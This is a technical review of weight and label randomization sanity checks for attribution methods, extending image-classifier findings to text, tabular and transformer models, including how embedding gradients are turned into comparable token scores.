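# Randomization sanity checks for attribution methods on text, tabular and transformer models

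## The two randomization tests and what they showed on image classifiers

An attribution method is a procedure that gives each input feature a score for its contribution to one output of a machine learning model. In an image classifier the features are pixels, and the scores form a heatmap, or saliency map. In a text classifier they are words or pieces of words, and in a model that rates loan applications they are the columns of a table. People use attributions to debug models and to justify single decisions. The correct scores are almost never available for comparison, and early on developers judged new methods mostly by eye, as Chaszczewicz (2023) recounts in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*

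In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that don't require knowing the correct attribution scores. The weight randomization test compares attributions from a trained model with those from the same architecture with some or all weights randomized. The label randomization test compares attributions from a model trained on true labels with those from one trained on shuffled labels. If the attributions stay similar in either test, the method is insensitive to what was randomized and is a poor guide to what the trained model learned.

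Several popular attribution methods failed the randomization tests, mainly on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. The failures are partly due to that design and to the nature of images, and only some of these causes apply to text, tables and transformers.

### Attribution methods

The linear model f(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ outputs 1 for the input (2, 5). One reasonable attribution is (3, −1), the change in output per unit of each feature. Another is (6, −5), the amount each term adds to the output. The feature x₁ matters three times as much as x₂ under the first attribution, but their contributions nearly cancel under the second. Most attribution methods for deep networks extend one of these two ideas.

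- Plain gradient: the derivative of one class's score with respect to each feature, taken at the given input. On the linear model it returns the weights, (3, −1).
- SmoothGrad: the average of the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. On the linear model this changes nothing.
- Input×Gradient: each feature's gradient times the feature's value, here (6, −5).
- Integrated Gradients: the average gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ (often a black image) to the input, times the distance travelled. In symbols, IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is the input multiplier. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), so with a zero baseline the linear model again gives (6, −5).
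- Grad-CAM: a method for convolutional networks. It takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weights each by the average gradient of the class score over that map, adds them up and sets negative values to zero. The result is coarse.
- Guided Backpropagation: a gradient with an altered backward pass. Many networks apply the function max(0, t), called a ReLU, to each unit. An ordinary gradient stops at units whose ReLU was off; Guided Backpropagation also stops it wherever the gradient arriving from above is negative. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result, pixel by pixel, by Grad-CAM.
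- SHAP: an estimate of Shapley values from game theory. A feature's score is the change in output when that feature joins the others, averaged over all orders of joining. On a linear model with independent features it is the weight times the feature's distance from its average.

Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the methods they compared, Integrated Gradients and the occlusion of single features among them, give identical scores on a linear model. Their disagreements on deep networks therefore come from the networks' nonlinearity. (Readers who check the linear case in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* will find an extra factor of one half for Integrated Gradients, which would break the sum property.)

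### How the 2018 study ran the tests

Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight randomization test in two forms. In cascading randomization, they replaced the output layer's weights with random draws, then did the same to each layer below it in turn until the whole network was random. In the single-layer form, they randomized one layer and left the others at their trained values. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, and a uniform distribution gave the same results. After each step, they recomputed the attributions for the same images.

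Their largest experiment used Inception v3, a deep convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, which they randomized block by block in 17 steps. They also trained a small convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron, which has fully connected layers and no convolutions, on both MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Researchers have since varied the procedure. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of metrics for explanations, lists the common forms as randomizing the entire network, single layers, or successive layers in either direction.

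The label randomization test compared attributions on the same test images from two networks, one trained on the true labels and the other trained on permuted labels until it fitted more than 95% of them. Deep networks can fit permuted labels by memorizing the examples, but accuracy on new images stayed at the level of guessing. Separately trained networks may differ in their attributions even with identical labels, so a retraining control is also useful for interpreting the result. This control measures the similarity between attributions from two models trained the same way but with different random seeds.

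The study used four measures of similarity. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixel scores, one using absolute values and the other keeping the signs. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares means, variances and covariances patch by patch. The fourth correlates histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarize the direction of local changes. The study applied SSIM and HOG only to ImageNet. To find the similarity that two unrelated attributions would show by chance, the team compared gradient maps with pure noise and got values within 0.002 of zero on all four measures.

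### Which methods passed

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed sharply as soon as the output layer was randomized. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed when the upper layers were randomized. When the team randomized all the weights of an Inception v4 network for estimating bone age from X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the original. The similarity measure matters even for a method that passes, since Grad-CAM's SSIM scores on Inception v3 stayed in the same high cluster as those of the two failing methods.

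Training on shuffled labels divided the methods similarly. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten zero, even though the network had learned nothing general about zeros. In Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient maps, many scores changed sign, but the outline of the digit remained.

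The result for those last two methods depends on how one computes the similarity. In *A Note about*, a reply to an earlier version of the study, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) attributed the apparent insensitivity of Integrated Gradients on MNIST to including black pixels and ignoring the signs of the scores. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. With a black baseline, the input multiplier is zero at these pixels, so they score zero whatever the weights. Any two networks' maps therefore tie on most of their entries, and the rank correlation of absolute scores is near 1.0. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was random, and it stayed there. When they included all the pixels but kept the signs, it fell to 0.0.

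The plateau at 0.4 is itself a chance level. If one digit is multiplied by two unrelated random vectors, the absolute values of the products still correlate at 0.424 on average, because both contain the same digit. Pure noise, which puts chance at zero, is therefore the wrong baseline for a method with an input multiplier. The heatmaps can still mislead, because a person who looks at absolute values from a random network still sees a digit. Sundararajan and Taly agree that visualization needs more care.

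Similarity measures still disagree. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested the attribution method SplitLRP by randomizing the last three fully connected layers of VGG16, an older convolutional network. The maps from before and after randomization had a Spearman correlation of about 1.00 and a HOG similarity of about 0.99, but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56, which on its own would have suggested a considerable change.

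### Why an untrained network can give a plausible map

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. It uses no model or training data, yet Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to several saliency maps. In an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), they had conjectured that a network's low-level features dominate explanations and that the architecture largely shapes those features before training.

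A one-layer network makes the idea concrete. Slide a single 3×3 filter w over a grey image, apply a ReLU at every position and add up the results. Let a be 1 at positions where the ReLU is on and 0 elsewhere. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is then

∂f/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ, with k and l running from −1 to 1.

The image affects this sum only through whether each of the nine units around the pixel is on or off. In a patch of uniform brightness, every unit receives that brightness times the sum of the filter's weights, so the nine units are either all on or all off, and the gradient is constant across the patch. At a border, some units switch, which changes the gradient. Outlines can therefore appear whether the filter is learned or random.

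In the reviews NIPS published for the paper (2018), one reviewer doubted that this counts against the attribution methods. The reviewer argued that a one-layer convolutional network combines edge detection and local pooling, so a map full of edges may describe it correctly. That seems right for such a simple network, but it does not justify a map that stays the same when a deep classifier's output turns to noise.

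Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, derived a stronger result for Guided Backpropagation. They analysed a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer, all with random Gaussian weights. Given enough filters, the Guided Backpropagation map for any class approximates the input image, while the plain gradient approximates random noise. For each image patch, the forward ReLU keeps only the filters that respond positively, and random filters selected this way average out to a scaled copy of the patch. The backward ReLU keeps only positive weights from the layer above, so these filters add up. The plain gradient keeps both positive and negative weights, so the filters cancel. The number of filters needed grows with filter size. For a 3×3 colour filter, which has 27 weights, on the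 order of a thousand filters are enough for an error below 0.1.

Other methods fail because of how they propagate relevance backward, which has little to do with edges. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) examined eight methods that replace the gradient with their own backward rules, including variants of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which distributes a relevance score from the output down to the input. All except DeepLIFT gave maps that were independent of the weights in later layers. Several of these methods multiply the relevance at each layer by a matrix without negative entries. A long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, C = cγᵀ. For any vector v, Cv = c(γᵀv), which always lies along c. The later layers supply v, so they can change only the overall scale or sign of the map. DeepLIFT avoids this because it mixes positive and negative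 contributions. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, it converged to rank one as well.

### What a pass or a failure licenses

A failure counts against a method for uses that need sensitivity to the model, such as debugging or describing the relationship a model has learned. It does not prove that the method ignores the weights on every task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that an MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network and a trained one may both yield a map of the digit, which seems to be the correct map. They built tasks in which only part of the image matters. In one, they paired a picture of an espresso with one of a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. With both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation, the trained network's maps covered the espresso, while a random network's maps covered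 both pictures.

So Guided Backpropagation does depend on the weights in some settings. But Yona and Greenfeld compared networks that differ at every depth, so their result doesn't address the more damaging observation that the maps stay the same when only the last layer is random. Nie and colleagues also found that the maps barely change from one class to another. The objection therefore still applies when the maps are used to explain why a network chose one class over another.

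The label test provides weaker support for its conclusion. As a NIPS reviewer noted, the features that help a network classify an image may also help it memorize that image, in which case some similarity between the two maps is legitimate.

Passing the two checks is weak evidence that an attribution method is sound. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), in a reporting checklist for the field, describes both checks as necessary but neither as sufficient. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that noise passes easily, because maps with zero covariance achieve very low SSIM, which counts as a good result, and plain gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise. They also ran an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet images, blurring the 30 regions with the highest scores and recording how far the prediction fell. Guided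 Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient on this test, although it did worse under cascading randomization. Occlusion is also imperfect, since blurred images are unlike the training data, but the reversal is a good reason to follow Binder and colleagues' advice and use the weight test as a yes-or-no check, without ranking the methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One version averages attributions over 50 noisy copies of each input before comparing them. This raised the SSIM of gradient-based methods and narrowed the largest gap between methods on VGG-16 from about 0.38 to 0.34. The other version, instead of comparing maps, measures the relative increase in the entropy of the attribution scores' histogram after full randomization. By that measure, no method came out best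 across the datasets and networks. A simpler remedy is to change the similarity measures. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports Spearman and HOG and deliberately omits SSIM. It also counts a flat map as similarity 0, because KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, produced completely flat maps on a fully random network.

### Which causes can reach a transformer

Most current text classifiers and many image classifiers are transformers. A transformer takes its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and square patches in an image. Each token is represented by an embedding, a vector of typically several hundred numbers, and these vectors pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer computes a set of weights for every token over the available tokens and uses them to mix information from those tokens. The weights in each set are non-negative and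 sum to one. In an example from Chaszczewicz, a model received the question "Where is Sandra?" and a passage in which Sandra travels to the garden, and the largest attention weight fell on "garden". A small fully connected network then processes each vector separately. A residual connection around each of these two steps adds the step's output to its input instead of replacing the input, so h becomes h + g(h). The pretrained stack of blocks is called the encoder, and developers place a small classifier, called the head, on top of it for a particular task.

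The edge argument depends on applying one small filter at every position and on inputs having flat areas and sharp borders. Neighbouring words do not vary smoothly, and the order of columns in a table is usually arbitrary. The image-recovery theorem depends on small filters and ReLUs, whereas attention links distant tokens directly and most transformers use smoother functions than the ReLU. We therefore cannot use the theorem to predict the result for such a model.

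Other causes also apply outside images. Shared zeros can inflate a rank correlation in a table with many empty columns, just as they do on MNIST. The rank-one argument applies to any non-negative matrices, and Sixt and colleagues expect convergence to be faster in fully connected layers than in convolutional ones. Multiplying by the input has the same effect as it does on images, though in text the inputs are embeddings, which are themselves learned weights.

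Residual connections matter most when planning a weight randomization test, because they carry signal past the randomized weights. Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of ResNet-34, an image classifier with residual connections, and the scores for its 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original scores. The LRP maps also barely changed. Binder and colleagues approximate the network as A(x; θ) + B(x), where θ is the random weights and B is the signal that bypasses them. A faithful attribution has to preserve the part that comes from B. A standard transformer block contains two of these bypasses, so stable attributions after randomizing a single block are weak evidence about the method unless one also checks how much the model's output changed.

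## Choosing which weights to randomize in a pretrained transformer

A transformer classifier usually learns in two stages. Pretraining on a large collection of text or images sets the encoder's weights, and fine-tuning on labelled examples then adjusts them and trains a new head. A "random" version can keep nearly all of what the model learned or none of it, depending on which weights the tester replaces. Weight randomization tests in two studies can therefore be very different experiments.

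### From the head to the whole encoder

The smallest change is to replace only the head, as Zafar and colleagues did with text classifiers. The new model predicts labels at random, but its encoder still contains everything learned in pretraining, plus anything learned in fine-tuning if the tester keeps the fine-tuned encoder.

Gradient attributions can stay similar when the tester randomizes only the linear head. Let h be the vector that the encoder passes to a head with weights w, so that the class score is w·h. The gradient with respect to the embedding eᵢ of token i is Jᵢᵀw, where Jᵢ is the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to eᵢ. Changing w does not change Jᵢ. If the entries of w are independent with mean 0 and variance σ², the expected squared length of the gradient is σ² times the sum of the squared entries of Jᵢ. Tokens with a strong effect on h therefore tend to have long gradients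 under any random head, and the trained head may well rank the tokens similarly. Similar attributions before and after randomization thus need not mean that the method ignores the model, because they may correctly describe the unchanged encoder. Signed scores, however, average zero over many random heads, because a random head is as likely to be −w as w, and replacing w with −w reverses every sign.

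A variant of this test restores the encoder to its pretrained weights before adding the new head, which removes the effect of fine-tuning but keeps everything the encoder learned in pretraining.

The next step is to randomize upper blocks along with the head, usually in a cascade like the one Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran on a text classifier. The lower blocks still compute their trained features, and the residual connections carry those features past the random blocks to the head.

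Randomizing the whole encoder sounds final, but the phrase often hides exceptions. *Playing the network backward* reports similarities for a "fully randomized" ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The test replaced the convolutional and linear layers. It kept the pretrained normalization parameters, the positional embeddings and the class token, an extra learned token whose final vector goes to the head. It also kept the query, key and value projections, the matrices from which each attention layer computes its weights and the content it mixes. Much of the trained attention machinery therefore remained in the random model. (A later passage in the same appendix has the attribution cascade replacing these projections in the last block, so anyone reproducing the numbers should check the code.)

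Such exceptions are easy to miss in code. If a library packs the three projections into one parameter outside any linear layer, a loop over linear layers skips them. The remedy is to compare every parameter with its original value after randomization and publish a list of those that did not change. Creating the random model from scratch can cause a different problem. According to the same paper, a new vision transformer from the torchvision library has a head made entirely of zeros. Gradients through such a head are zero for every image, so a test on them is meaningless.

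### Embeddings, positions and normalization

The embedding table assigns one learned vector to each token. If only the encoder is randomized, words with related meanings still enter it as related vectors. Methods such as Input×Gradient also multiply by these vectors, so the trained and random models share one factor of every score. Replacing the table with random vectors removes both the learned relationships and the shared factor, but repeated occurrences of a word still receive the same vector.

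*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared randomized variants of Pythia, a family of language models with published initial weights. One variant randomized all the weights, while another kept the embedding table and the matrix that turns final vectors into word scores. A control kept the trained weights but replaced the input for every token with fresh noise, so two occurrences of the same word received unrelated inputs. This control is also useful for testing attributions because it removes word identity, which remains even when all the weights are randomized. In models that use a single matrix for both the embedding table and the word scores, the tester can't separate the effects of randomizing each.

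Positional embeddings are vectors that mark a token's place in the sequence. If they keep their trained values, an attribution method that favours the first token or the centre of an image may do so in both the original and the randomized model. Some transformers compute positions from a fixed formula, so they have no positional weights to randomize. In those models, a preference for certain positions can survive even after every learned weight has been randomized.

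Layer normalization rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and variance, then multiplies each dimension by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. These gains and biases make up only about 38,000 of the roughly 110 million parameters in the base version of BERT, a widely used text encoder. They can still matter, because a large gain makes one dimension count for more in every token. Gains usually start at 1 and biases at 0, so resetting them to their initial values involves no randomness. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also reset the variables of batch normalization, a related technique common in convolutional networks, whereas *Playing the network backward* kept the normalization parameters of all its networks.

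### Fresh weights, matched noise or shuffled weights

Replacement weights can come from the initialization distribution, from noise matched to the trained weights, or from shuffling the trained weights. Fresh initialization recreates an untrained model, but it also changes the size of the weights, which may have grown a lot during training. Larger query and key weights make attention more uneven, so a freshly initialized model may spread its attention almost evenly merely because its weights are small.

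Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix randomizes the weights without changing their scale. Heap and colleagues compared Pythia models randomized this way with the trained models and with Pythia's true initial weights. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations into simpler features, on every version. On their measures, the models with matched noise resembled the trained models more closely than the true initial models did, most clearly in the size of the activations in larger models. They suspect that the size of the weights explains this. A tester who uses only fresh initialization could therefore attribute a change in the explanations entirely to lost knowledge when part of it comes from the change in scale.

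Shuffling goes further and keeps every individual value, including rare large ones. Permuting all entries of a matrix destroys its structure, but permuting whole rows leaves each row intact. In an embedding table, a row shuffle gives every word the vector of some other word, which breaks the link between words and meanings without changing the set of vectors.

Papers do not always make clear which randomization procedure was used. Binder and colleagues describe the check as a random permutation of parameters, but in their experiments they reset the layers with a standard initialization. Running both a fresh initialization and a shuffle on a transformer takes little compute. If the attributions change under only one of them, the result depends on the weights' scale or distribution and needs further investigation.

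### Why attributions can persist under top-down randomization

Binder and colleagues argue that randomizing from the output layer down leaves lower-layer features intact, which limits how much even a faithful attribution can change. They write the partly randomized model as g(φ(x), θ), where φ is the intact lower part and θ the random weights of the upper part g. If φ does not respond to an input feature, the whole model cannot respond to it either, whatever g is. A faithful method should give that feature a score near zero both before and after randomization, and these shared low scores raise the similarity between the two attributions.

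They illustrated this on VGG-16 by keeping the layers up to the twelfth and randomizing the rest with five different seeds. In LRP maps for three photographs, a lake surface, skin and grass still had low relevance, while the outlines of a fish and a golf ball stayed visible. When they explained the activations at layer 12 without any classifier above it, the lake and the grass already had low relevance. Three images judged by eye are weak evidence, and LRP's own sensitivity is in dispute. The argument about unresponsive features is stronger because it holds for any faithful method.

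Their second argument concerns large activations. Suppose a neuron receives two groups of activations, and every member of the large group L is at least K times the size of every member of the small group S. Give all of them independent random weights from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the total from L is positive, the probability that the total from S is at least as great is no more than

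1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(K · √(|L|/|S|)),

where |L| and |S| are the sizes of the groups. For groups of equal size and K = 10, the bound is about 3%. It rises to 25% if the small activations are a hundred times as numerous. Estimates from the activations of three trained image classifiers also gave rather low probabilities. Regions with large activations therefore tend to keep dominating the output, and the maps, whatever random layers sit above them.

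The proof is for ReLU networks, but its sums depend only on the squares of the activations, so the bound also covers the negative values found in transformers if "large" means large in absolute value. The bound implies less when a transformer uses layer normalization, which gives every token's vector the same length before applying the learned gain. A token therefore cannot dominate the next layer through size alone, although single dimensions within it still can.

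Residual connections preserve relevance as well as activation sizes. In their ResNet-34 experiment, Binder and colleagues split the LRP maps into the relevance that passed through the residual connection and the relevance that passed through the random weights. The residual part stayed practically the same, while the other part changed strongly but was too weak to alter the whole map much. They propose leaving the residual part out of the comparison, and also ignoring input features to which the model does not respond. Both ideas would make the test fairer, but Binder and colleagues concede that they are hard to define formally or depend on the architecture.

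Comparing two random models is easier. *Playing the network backward* did so by measuring the distance between the paths along which two networks pass relevance backward. Over 500 rounds, two independently randomized copies of ViT-B/16 were about 0.96 apart on a scale with a maximum of 1, so a trained and a random model at that distance are as different as two random ones. The same control works for attributions. If two copies with the same encoder but different random heads agree with each other as much as either agrees with the trained model, the trained head contributes nothing to the similarity.

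### Bottom-up order and single layers

Starting randomization at the input avoids leaving the lower features intact. Hedström and colleagues compared the bottom-up and top-down orders on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. In every case, ImageNet accuracy fell to about 0.001, which is chance level, as soon as they randomized the first layer in the sequence. The SSIM of the attributions fell faster in the bottom-up order, and the gaps between methods narrowed. Guided Backpropagation and one version of LRP changed clearly in this order, although they had seemed almost unaffected by top-down randomization. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

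Chance accuracy is therefore a poor sign that a model has lost its trained features, because randomizing the output layer alone is enough to produce it. Hedström and colleagues also looked at explanations of intermediate layers. Randomizing the lowest layer disrupted these and the explanation of the final output, while randomizing the highest layer affected only the final output's explanation, and less strongly.

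The bottom-up order also has a weakness. Once the first layer is random, the trained layers above it receive inputs unlike any in training. A change in the attributions at that step shows that the method responds to the first layer or its effects, but reveals little about the upper layers. In a text model, the first layer randomized would usually be the embedding table. Hedström and colleagues call for more experiments on bottom-up randomization and suggest the simpler alternative of comparing the trained model only with a fully random one.

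Single-layer randomization can show which layer an attribution depends on, but residual connections affect it more than they affect cumulative randomization. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tested a method for explaining how far apart a model places two inputs, shuffling weights cumulatively in both orders and one layer at a time. In both cumulative orders, the Spearman correlation with the original map was 0.30 or lower at every step. With one layer shuffled at a time, it was about 0.1 for three layers and 0.92 for the fourth. Without a record of how the output changed, the high value could mean either that the method is insensitive to that layer or that the layer has little effect on the output.

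Even full randomization needs more than one similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a small vision transformer with built-in explanation maps. The maps from before and after full randomization had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but their rank correlation was −0.163 and their top 10% of patches overlapped only at chance level. The maps were smooth, which inflates cosine similarity regardless of how the patches are ranked.

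### An illustration: blocks that change nothing

An extreme case shows what residual connections can do to token attributions. Suppose every block is so close to the identity that it passes its input on unchanged, and the head averages the n token vectors before applying its weights w. The class score, or logit, is then

f = w · (1/n) Σᵢ eᵢ.

The gradient with respect to each embedding is w/n, the same vector for every token. If the token score is the length of this gradient, all tokens get the same score, whatever w is. Input×Gradient, summed over the embedding dimensions, gives token i the score w·eᵢ/n, which differs between tokens.

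Take the three tokens "a", "great" and "film" with embeddings (0, 1), (3, 0) and (1, 1), and a trained head w = (2, −1). Leaving out the factor 1/3, the Input×Gradient scores are −1, 6 and 1. A random head (−1, 1) gives 1, −3 and 0, which reverses the order. But "great" has the largest absolute score under both heads, because it has the longest embedding. Under each head, the gradient has the same length for every token, so the two sets of lengths have a cosine similarity of 1 and an undefined rank correlation. The plain gradient is correct here, because the same small step in any token's embedding has the same effect on the output.

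The example's most serious omission is final normalization. If the model normalizes each token's vector before averaging, multiplying an embedding by a constant no longer changes the output, apart from the effect of a tiny stabilizing term. Input×Gradient measures the effect of this scaling, so every token's score falls to almost zero. The gradient lengths also stop being equal. If the head reads only the first token instead of averaging, as in many BERT classifiers, the other tokens have no effect on the output and both methods give them a score of zero.

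A freshly initialized model can come near this limit in one respect, which is that attention hardly mixes the tokens. A BERT-style block normalizes its vectors after each residual connection. If those vectors have 768 entries and the random weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, then by a rough calculation attention over 100 unrelated tokens adds about 0.03 to entries of typical size 1, while the fully connected network adds about 0.36, which is too much to ignore. In models that normalize only inside the bypassed layers, fresh embeddings with entries of typical size 0.02 would be smaller than either addition, so the approximation fails.

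### Shuffled labels and fine-tuning

The label randomization test doesn't require choosing which weights to replace, and it also works for models without weight layers. With a pretrained model, though, the tester has to decide which weights to start training from and which of them to update.

If both models start from the same pretrained encoder, shuffling the labels affects only what fine-tuning adds, so similar attributions may come from the shared pretrained weights. Training both models from random weights would avoid this, but on a small dataset the true-label model would probably be much weaker than the one people use. It is more practical to keep the pretrained encoder and interpret the test as a check on fine-tuning. The retraining control should then use the same encoder, with a new random head and a new order of examples.

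The tester must also confirm that the model memorized the shuffled labels. The threshold of 95% training accuracy in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* suits balanced data with many classes. With two equally common classes, a shuffle leaves about half of the labels correct. If 90% of examples belong to one class, about 82% of labels stay correct, and a model that always predicts the common class reaches 90% without memorizing anything. Training accuracy on the examples whose labels changed is a better check. Accuracy on new data should be at chance, measured class by class if the classes differ in size. Ordinary fine-tuning often stops after a few passes through the data or when validation accuracy stops improving, but memorization may need many more passes and weaker regularization. The tester should also remove duplicate texts, because shuffling can give them contradictory labels.

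Freezing the encoder makes it much harder to memorize random labels. A linear head on 768 numbers has 769 weights, including the bias. By Cover's counting theorem, it has an even chance of perfectly fitting random binary labels on about 1,540 examples, twice the number of weights. The probability falls quickly beyond that, so the head cannot memorize a dataset of 25,000 reviews. It learns little, and the encoder stays the same, which makes the test resemble head-only randomization. Anyone reporting a label test should therefore state whether the encoder was frozen.

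Label randomization also takes more compute than weight randomization, which requires new attributions but no training. It requires at least one additional fine-tuning run, plus another for the retraining control. If normal fine-tuning takes 3 passes through the data and memorization takes 30, three shuffled runs take 90 passes, thirty times as many as fine-tuning the original model.

| Do the attributions depend on… | What to randomize | What stays trained |
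|---|---|---|
| the trained head? | Head only | The whole encoder |
| what fine-tuning changed? | Head, with the encoder restored to its pretrained weights | Everything from pretraining |
| the upper blocks? | Head and blocks from the top down, recording the change in output | Lower blocks and embeddings |
| more than the word vectors? | Everything except the embedding table | Word vectors |
| anything the model learned? | All parameters, including positions and normalization | Nothing |
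| the link between inputs and labels? | Training labels, followed by new fine-tuning | The pretrained starting point |

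## From embedding gradients to comparable token scores

On a greyscale image, the gradient of a class score has one entry per pixel, so a tester can plot it directly. On a colour image, it has three entries per pixel. In text, each token enters the model as an embedding, so a gradient method returns a vector for every token, with 768 entries in the base version of BERT. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) notes that a single embedding dimension has no meaning for a reader, so the tester has to reduce each vector to one token score. The choice of reduction can determine whether a method passes the weight randomization test.

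### Adding up the dimensions or taking the length

Let eᵢ be the embedding of token i and gᵢ the gradient of the class score with respect to it. The two most common token scores are

sum: sᵢ = eᵢ · gᵢ = Σₖ eᵢₖgᵢₖ

length: ℓᵢ = ‖gᵢ‖ = √(Σₖ gᵢₖ²).

The sum adds up Input×Gradient over the embedding dimensions and can be negative, while the length is the L2 norm of the plain gradient and is never negative. *ABLE* (2026) uses the sum to compare language models by their attributions, and *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) uses the length to detect hidden trigger words in a model's input.

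Suppose a model with three embedding dimensions reads a film review, and two of its tokens have these values:

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Products | Sum | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plot | (2, 1, −1) | (1, −3, −1) | 2, −3, 1 | 0 | 3.3 |
| dull | (1, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 0) | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1.4 |

The products for "plot" cancel, so "dull" ranks first by the sum, although "plot" ranks first by the length. Both rankings are valid. The sum estimates how far the class score would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero. The length estimates the largest change in the class score that any step of size 1 in the embedding could cause. The token "plot" has a strong influence in some directions, but the direction that shrinks its embedding is not one of them.

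*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) lists further reductions, including the mean of the gradient's entries. This mean is hard to justify because it depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Rotating the axes of the embedding space and undoing the rotation before the first block changes the mean, but not the model's outputs or any of the sums and lengths defined above.

The reduction makes a large difference. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, removed tokens from the highest score downwards until the model's prediction changed. With Integrated Gradients on BERT and single sentences from film reviews, they had to remove 38% of the tokens using lengths, 71% using the Input×Gradient reduction, and 61% in random order. They therefore used only lengths in their randomization tests. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues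 (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, summed Integrated Gradients over the embedding dimensions instead, so the two studies tested different token scores.

A third comparison also favoured the length. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, gave multilingual models a text and its translation and correlated the scores of matching words. For Input×Gradient, the average Spearman correlation was 0.06 when they averaged the products over the dimensions, which ranks tokens exactly as the sum does, and 0.72 when they took the length of the vector of products. They interpret high agreement as faithfulness to the model. However, a score computed only from one layer's activations, without using the model's output, reached 0.70, so high agreement can come from the encoder alone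 and doesn't establish faithfulness.

### What a random head does to sums and lengths

The effect of replacing the head follows from the definitions. What follows is a derivation, not a published experimental finding. As before, the linear head has weights w and Jᵢ holds the derivatives of the encoder's output h with respect to eᵢ, so the gradient at token i is gᵢ = Jᵢᵀw. With M = JᵢJᵢᵀ, its squared length is

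‖gᵢ‖² = wᵀMw = Σₖ Σₗ wₖwₗMₖₗ.

Suppose the entries of w are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ². The average of wₖwₗ is then σ² when k = l and 0 otherwise, so only the diagonal of M contributes. The diagonal adds up to ‖Jᵢ‖², the sum of the squared entries of Jᵢ, which gives

E‖gᵢ‖² = σ²‖Jᵢ‖².

The encoder alone therefore sets the average squared length. For the sum, rearranging gives

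sᵢ = eᵢ · Jᵢᵀw = w · (Jᵢeᵢ),

which has mean 0 and variance σ²‖Jᵢeᵢ‖². The encoder determines how large this score tends to be, but its sign depends on the head.

Suppose token A has the embedding (1, 1) and a diagonal matrix Jᵢ with entries 3 and 4, while token B has the embedding (2, −1) and a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 1. Under a head (w₁, w₂), the squared gradient lengths are 9w₁² + 16w₂² for A and w₁² + w₂² for B, so A ranks first under any nonzero head. The sums of gradient times input are 3w₁ + 4w₂ for A and 2w₁ − w₂ for B, so their ranking depends on the head. A ranks first under the head (1, 0), by 3 to 2, but B ranks first under the head (1, −1), by 3 to −1.

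The ranking by length is not always this stable, because the formula gives only an average over heads. If a token affects r directions of h about equally and the weights are normally distributed, the squared length varies around its average with a relative standard deviation of √(2/r). This is 20% for r = 50 and 141% for r = 1, so tokens that each act on a different single direction can easily swap ranks. If all tokens act on the same single direction, a new head multiplies every length by the same number and the ranking cannot change. Fine-tuning may push an encoder towards this shared direction, because moving h along the direction that separates the classes lowers the loss. The ranking by length would then stay the same under a random head because the encoder had learned which words matter.

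Hidden layers in the head do not necessarily change the result. Zafar and colleagues used a head with 512 hidden ReLU units. If the biases are zero and the random weights are symmetric around zero, each unit is active in half of all draws, and the average squared length of token i's gradient is 256σ₁²σ₂²‖Jᵢ‖², where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the weights in the two layers. Randomizing encoder blocks is different because it changes Jᵢ.

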